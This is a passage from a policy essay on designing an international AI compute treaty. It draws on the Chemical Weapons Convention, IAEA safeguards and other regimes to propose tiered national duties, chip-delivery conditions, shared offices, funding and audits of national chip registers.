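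Low priority is a less convincing explanation here than it was for chemical weapons, because European leaders often talk about AI. But their interest does not necessarily help pass a bill about which regulator inspects which product. The EU's decision to postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 may have further reduced the pressure on countries that were still late in 2026. It cannot explain why they missed the original date, because it became law only in July 2026.

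The Commission can take a government to court for missing the deadline, after a formal warning. According to 72news.ru, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, was still asking it to start that process in November 2026. The Commission had previously sent formal notices to 18 member states for failing to appoint a coordinator under the Data Governance Act, an earlier EU law (Agence Europe).

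Many of the same governments were late again. Of the 18 that received those notices, 14 had not named both AI authorities by June 2026, compared with four of the other nine. The notices may have led governments to appoint data coordinators, but they evidently did not lead most of them to comply with the next law on time.

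## Which treaty designs could prevent the same gap for AI?

An AI treaty would probably leave a smaller implementation gap than the Chemical Weapons Convention if it required little of countries with few chips and allowed chip deliveries only to countries with a working national register. An international body could check those registers against manufacturers' sales records, so it would not have to rely on governments' own reports. The number of countries that need a national monitoring body depends on where the chips are and how small a cluster the treaty has to detect.

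### Counting chips instead of countries

By July 2025 about two thirds of the Convention's parties had reported complete laws. That count gives every party the same weight, which would be misleading for AI because so few countries hold most of the computing capacity. A better measure is coverage, *C*:

*C* = *s*₁*a*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of parties, and each *s* is one party's share of world computing capacity. The matching *a* is 1 if that party has a working national authority and 0 if not. Countries outside the treaty add nothing to the sum, but their chips still count in the world total.

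In this invented example, nine parties hold 60%, 20%, 8%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the world's capacity, and six of them have a working authority.

| Parties without a working authority | Share of parties covered | Share of capacity covered |
|---|---|---|
| The three smallest | 67% | 97% |
| The largest and two of the smallest | 67% | 38% |
| The three largest | 67% | 12% |

Coverage can also fall without any country changing its laws. Suppose the three smallest parties have no authority, so coverage is 97%. If companies then move a quarter of the world's capacity from the largest country to one of these three, coverage drops to 72%. If they instead keep the old data centres and add new ones there with half the original world capacity, coverage drops to 65%. In both cases, six of the nine parties still have a working authority.

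Monitoring a high percentage of chips can still leave many unmonitored. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a country with 1% of them would have 100,000. On their assumptions about speed, a cluster of that size would exceed the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three hours.

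### Does every country need a monitoring body?

One argument for leaving most countries out of an AI treaty is that the United States and China had about nine tenths of the AI computing capacity that researchers counted in 2025. If a treaty needed laws from 193 parliaments, some could still be missing decades later, as they are under the Convention. A few companies also make nearly all the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory with little help from buyers' governments.

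Chips and the companies that rent them can move to places where nobody monitors them. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They also rely on domestic authorities to find the smaller clusters. At 700 watts each, 200 H100s draw about 140 kilowatts, far too little to stand out on a satellite image. A local customs office or electricity company has a better chance of noticing them.

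Much of this disagreement depends on how large a training run the treaty bans. The table applies Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed to their limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and to one a hundred times higher. It also assumes large clusters run as efficiently as small ones.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Can other countries find it from outside? |
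|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |

Under the milder limit, a banned run would take so many chips that foreign intelligence services could probably find the site, so only countries with large data centres would need a strong national body. Under the stricter limit, a company with 100 chips could break the ban in a few months almost anywhere, so nearly every country would need a national body to look for such violations.

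But the milder treaty would soon become more demanding. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after about four years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could produce what once took 10<sup>26</sup>. Parliaments can take longer than that to pass a law, so it makes sense to start early on a small set of duties for every country, even if only a few countries need the full set at first.

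### Which designs AI researchers have proposed

Scher and colleagues' draft already includes international inspectors, compulsory funding, fixed deadlines, challenge inspections and a ban on selling chips to countries outside the treaty. But it applies these mostly to chips, training runs and the coalition's budget, and hardly to the national offices. The suggestions below for making those offices work, including a self-updating national law and shared regional offices, are mostly inferences from the chemical case.

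Other researchers have paid little attention to national offices because they focus on technology or international institutions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, examines whether methods of tracking and checking chips are technically feasible but leaves out legal and sovereignty problems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the Convention as a model for a global register of chips and compulsory declarations of data centres. It cites the treaty's 193 parties and the destruction of nearly all declared stockpiles, but many parties still lack the laws needed to implement the treaty.

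### 1. Light duties for most countries and heavy ones for a few

Most countries could have just three duties: name a contact point, make owners report any cluster above the threshold, and let international inspectors check. Countries with large data centres would also have to license training runs and monitor the sites continuously. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a related approach, in which national rules apply only to training runs above a computing threshold. The Convention also has two tiers, but a third of its parties have not completed even the lower one, so the lower tier for AI should require less than the Convention's seven initial measures.

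The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had a light tier since 1974. Its safeguards agreements let it check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and a country with little or no such material can add a "small quantities protocol" to its agreement. The original protocol suspended most of the detailed procedures for as long as the country qualified, according to the IAEA. A qualifying country could have up to a kilogram of plutonium, or larger amounts of uranium, but none of it in a reactor or other nuclear facility (Arms Control Association).

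However, the protocol also suspended the IAEA's right to inspect and the country's duty to send a first report of its nuclear material. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the IAEA therefore could not verify that a country qualified for the light tier. The IAEA accepted the country's claim unless it had information that cast doubt on it.

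In September 2005 the IAEA's board decided to keep the protocol but revise it (IAEA). The revised text restores the first report and the right to inspect, but it applies to a country with the original text only once that country agrees to the change. By 30 June 2025, almost twenty years later, 86 countries had the revised text and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about whether nuclear material in those 13 countries stays in peaceful use. The number of countries with the original text had been 15 for 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, and it fell to 11 by the end of 2025, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

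An AI treaty could avoid this by keeping a first report and a right of inspection in the light tier, and by letting the treaty body update the terms for every country at once.

A light tier could also attract companies that want to avoid the heavy one. The treaty would therefore have to move a country to the heavy tier as soon as its chips pass a set number, and preferably when somebody orders them, because a company can fill a large data centre with chips faster than a parliament can pass a law. The IAEA's system is slower. Saudi Arabia gave up its original protocol only in the year to June 2025, when it was already building its first research reactor.

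Some governments would object that two tiers treat countries unequally. The IAEA responds to this concern by using the same method for every country and letting the results differ. For a growing number of countries, it estimates how long each would need to obtain material for a weapon, in categories ranging from two years or less to five years or more. It then checks the shorter routes to that material more often. An AI body could similarly estimate how quickly the chips in each country could complete a banned training run.

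### 2. Chip deliveries that depend on a working register

Scher and colleagues' draft would normally allow AI chip sales only to member countries. Belfield has proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A ban on sales to non-members gives countries a good reason to join, but not to pass implementing laws afterwards. The Convention's export bans have the same weakness.

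The treaty could instead allow large deliveries only to countries with a working law and office. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has had a comparable rule since 1992. With a few exceptions, its members sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. CITES and the Financial Action Task Force likewise got some of their fastest results from countries that stood to lose trade or finance.

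The obvious drawback is that fewer countries might join, or join later. If the Convention had admitted only countries that had reported implementing measures, the first Conference in 1997 would have had no members. Countries left outside would have no duties under the treaty, and some might buy from China's growing chip industry if China did not apply the same rule.

The treaty can avoid most of this drawback by making membership easy and attaching the condition to deliveries. AI chips are typically in use for only a few years, so a country that wants to keep up has to keep buying them, and therefore has to keep meeting the condition. The condition would be weaker for chipmaking machines, since a country could join, build a factory and then withdraw. Scher and colleagues therefore require the United States and China to agree to each sale of such equipment, even between members.

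Hospitals and universities in a country with a slow parliament would still suffer for a delay they could not control. The treaty could let suppliers sell them small numbers of chips, or larger numbers if the buyer accepted international inspectors.

### 3. A national law that follows the treaty's thresholds

The treaty could come with a model law that defines a covered cluster by the treaty's threshold "as amended from time to time", so that national law would follow each change automatically. Many parties to the Convention have been slow to write the 2019 changes to the chemical schedules into their laws, and chip thresholds will probably need to change much more often.

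Automatic updating raises a constitutional problem. Suppose a university owns 12 H100s and the threshold drops from 16 to 8, a possible revision that Scher and colleagues mention. The university would immediately have an undeclared cluster, even though the national parliament had not changed the law. In many legal systems its staff could not go to prison for that, because only the legislature can create crimes and people must be able to find out what the law forbids.

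A US federal appeals court raised a similar objection in 2006, when it refused to enforce a decision made under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The parties had made the decision after the United States ratified the treaty. The court said that treating such decisions as binding law would raise serious constitutional problems, because an international body would in effect be making American law.

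A carefully written statute could meet much of this objection. The duty to report could follow the treaty at once, while fines and prison sentences would apply only after the government had published the new threshold and given owners time to comply. Parliament could also approve a range in advance, such as 4 to 16 chips, and require a new vote for any threshold outside it. British shipping law provides a precedent, since it has let ministers write regulations that refer to international rules as amended since 2015. Countries that cannot accept even this could let a minister copy each change into a regulation, which would be slower but still faster than passing a new act.

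### 4. Shared regional offices

Countries with few chips could share one office to keep their registers, train inspectors and deal with the international body. Two nuclear agencies already work across borders. In the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), companies that hold nuclear material report directly to the European Commission, which can send its own inspectors and penalise companies that break the rules. Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency (ABACC) in 1991, and its inspectors from each country check sites in the other.

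A new AI office might lack advantages that Euratom and ABACC had. Argentina, Brazil and the leading Euratom countries had their own nuclear specialists, whereas ten countries without a working register might have nobody to send to a shared office. Those ten countries' parliaments would still have to pass penalties and give the office's inspectors the right to enter buildings. Neighbours may also be tempted to overlook each other's failures, which is one reason the IAEA makes its own checks in both regions.

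Even so, one shared office needs far fewer specialists than ten national ones, and a group of countries could adopt the same short law. Several small countries in the eastern Caribbean already share a central bank and a supreme court. The EU's experience with its AI Act is also a reason to have a shared office do the work itself. The Commission's AI Office got its enforcement powers on schedule, while most member governments were late in naming their own authorities.

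Chips have an advantage over chemicals because people can use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest moving small clusters into larger monitored data centres, where the owners could still use them over the internet. If owners in a small country kept their chips in a data centre in a neighbouring country, that country's inspectors could do most of the inspections. The small country would still need a law against keeping an undeclared cluster within its borders.

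### 5. International inspectors where no national office works

International inspectors could directly register and monitor the chips in a country with no working national authority. Scher and colleagues' draft provides for continuous international monitoring of declared clusters in every member country. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that could check compliance remotely using cryptographic methods and later send auditors into data centres.

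The IAEA shows that this is possible on a large scale. It carried out nearly 3,000 verification activities in 2025 at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations (El Balad). Its cameras, seals and remote sensors helped it track nuclear material in places its inspectors had trouble reaching, particularly in Ukraine (IAEA). It also inspects sites in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

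But these cases all involve governments that cooperate and know where their nuclear sites are. Foreign inspectors cannot search a warehouse if the owner refuses, and they may never hear of a cluster that nobody had to report. Challenge inspections would help only with the few most suspicious sites, because the draft allows at most 20 a year in each country and both the United States and China must approve each one. A government that gets free monitoring also has less reason to set up its own office.

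Sales contracts could provide some of the missing legal power. A manufacturer could require buyers to accept inspections and could refuse to supply or support those who broke the agreement. Officials could also do part of the work before the chips arrive. In 1985 Indonesia, whose customs service was notoriously corrupt, hired the Swiss company SGS to inspect imports, mostly in the exporting countries. Similarly, inspectors at a chip factory could record serial numbers and destinations.

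Chips that stop working without a valid licence would further reduce the need for local officials. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes licences that the authorities could revoke, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the necessary controls do not yet exist in a reliable enough form. Until they do, international monitoring can make up for a weak inspectorate but not for the lack of any law. The treaty could charge governments that can afford it for the inspectors' time, so that they still have an incentive to build a national office.

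### 6. Assured funding

A national office has to pay salaries every year, so occasional gifts or workshops are of limited use. Scher and colleagues propose funding the coalition's regular budget through compulsory contributions from members of the Executive Council, who at first would be only the United States and China. Part of that money could support national offices.

Since 1991, the Montreal Protocol has had a Multilateral Fund that helps pay for small ozone offices in more than 140 developing countries. Richer countries refill the fund every three years according to an agreed scale. The OPCW's 2003 action plan had no such fund.

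Compulsory contributions do not guarantee enough money, however. The IAEA relies on them, yet *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* reports zero growth in its regular budget despite rising demand, and lists some activities as unfunded unless governments make extra contributions. A treaty with only two main payers would be even more exposed, since either one could cripple the system by withholding its share.

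A small charge on each chip sold would spread the risk. For example, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, so a 0.1% charge would raise about $3.1 million. If a two-person office in a poor country cost $100,000 a year, that would pay for about 30 offices for a year.

An AI treaty should collect the charge from the few chip manufacturers rather than from owners. Charging owners would require the very registers that the charge was meant to pay for, and governments might not report who owes money. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers, for example, get their money from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. They rely on governments to identify those companies, and some governments have repeatedly failed to do so.

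Funding can also keep an inactive office open. The treaty could provide funding for the first two years in advance and tie later payments to the office's results in practical tests.

### 7. Deadlines with consequences agreed in advance

The Convention's parties did not seriously debate penalties for late implementation until 2005, when most of them could have been penalized themselves. Negotiators of a new treaty could agree on the consequences before anyone knows which countries will be late.

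Scher and colleagues' draft sets deadlines for the register of chips. If a country violates the treaty, the Executive Council can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes. But none of these responses is automatic, and either the United States or China can block them. Nor would any government expect to face the more severe ones for a late register.

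Small and automatic consequences would be more believable. One possible sequence, given here only as an illustration, is:

| Time after the deadline | What happens unless the members vote to waive it |
|---|---|
| At once | International inspectors start a register, and the country gets drafting help |
| 6 months | The country cannot sit on the treaty's governing bodies |
| 12 months | Suppliers deliver large numbers of chips only to sites with international inspectors |

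The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used automatic decisions of this kind since 1995. Its members adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them agree to reject it, so the losing country cannot block the ruling alone. But a powerful member can still undermine such a system. By December 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments to the WTO's appeals body that it could no longer hear cases, so a losing country could stall a ruling by appealing.

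Automatic consequences also fall hardest on governments that cannot comply. Somalia would miss almost any deadline, and a government that expected to be punished might not join. The treaty could reduce this problem by suspending the time limit during a war and, for a poor country, starting it only after the country had received the help it asked for. It could also allow a majority vote to waive a penalty in hard cases, though a government that had simply delayed passing the law would have to request the waiver publicly.

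### 8. Tests of performance

A national office could report a complete law for years without checking a data centre, so the treaty body should test what the office can do. It could pick serial numbers at random from manufacturers' sales records and ask the office where each chip is. Inspectors would visit a few of those places. Scher and colleagues suggest spot checks of sales data to verify what countries declare, and the treaty body could use the same records to grade the office.

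A fairly small sample would reveal a bad register. If 10% of a country's chips are missing from it, the chance that a random sample of 30 serial numbers includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 96%

If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to about 26%, so the test is much better at exposing an office that does not work than at finding one hidden cluster. Some failures would also be innocent, such as when an owner has resold a chip abroad and the paperwork is late.

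Aviation provides a good precedent. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has audited how well national authorities oversee airlines and airports. In 2015 it publicly warned of serious safety concerns about Thailand's authority, and Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand replaced the authority that year, and the agency removed the warning in 2017. The audit probably led to this reform because other governments acted on the result, so a test of AI offices would work best if chip deliveries or funding depended on it.

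The IAEA combines self-reports with outside evidence. A questionnaire helps it assess how well national authorities perform and decide where they need support (IAEA). It also checks countries' declarations against its own inspections, satellite images and trade data.

Governments and companies may object that sales records reveal who is building what and how fast, but a sample of 30 chips would reveal much less than the full register that the draft would already require. The harder problem is that the test needs the cooperation of the manufacturers and their governments, above all the United States, Taiwan and China. If a manufacturer or its government withheld sales records, the body could still test offices on other manufacturers' chips, but it could not tell how many of that manufacturer's chips a country had.
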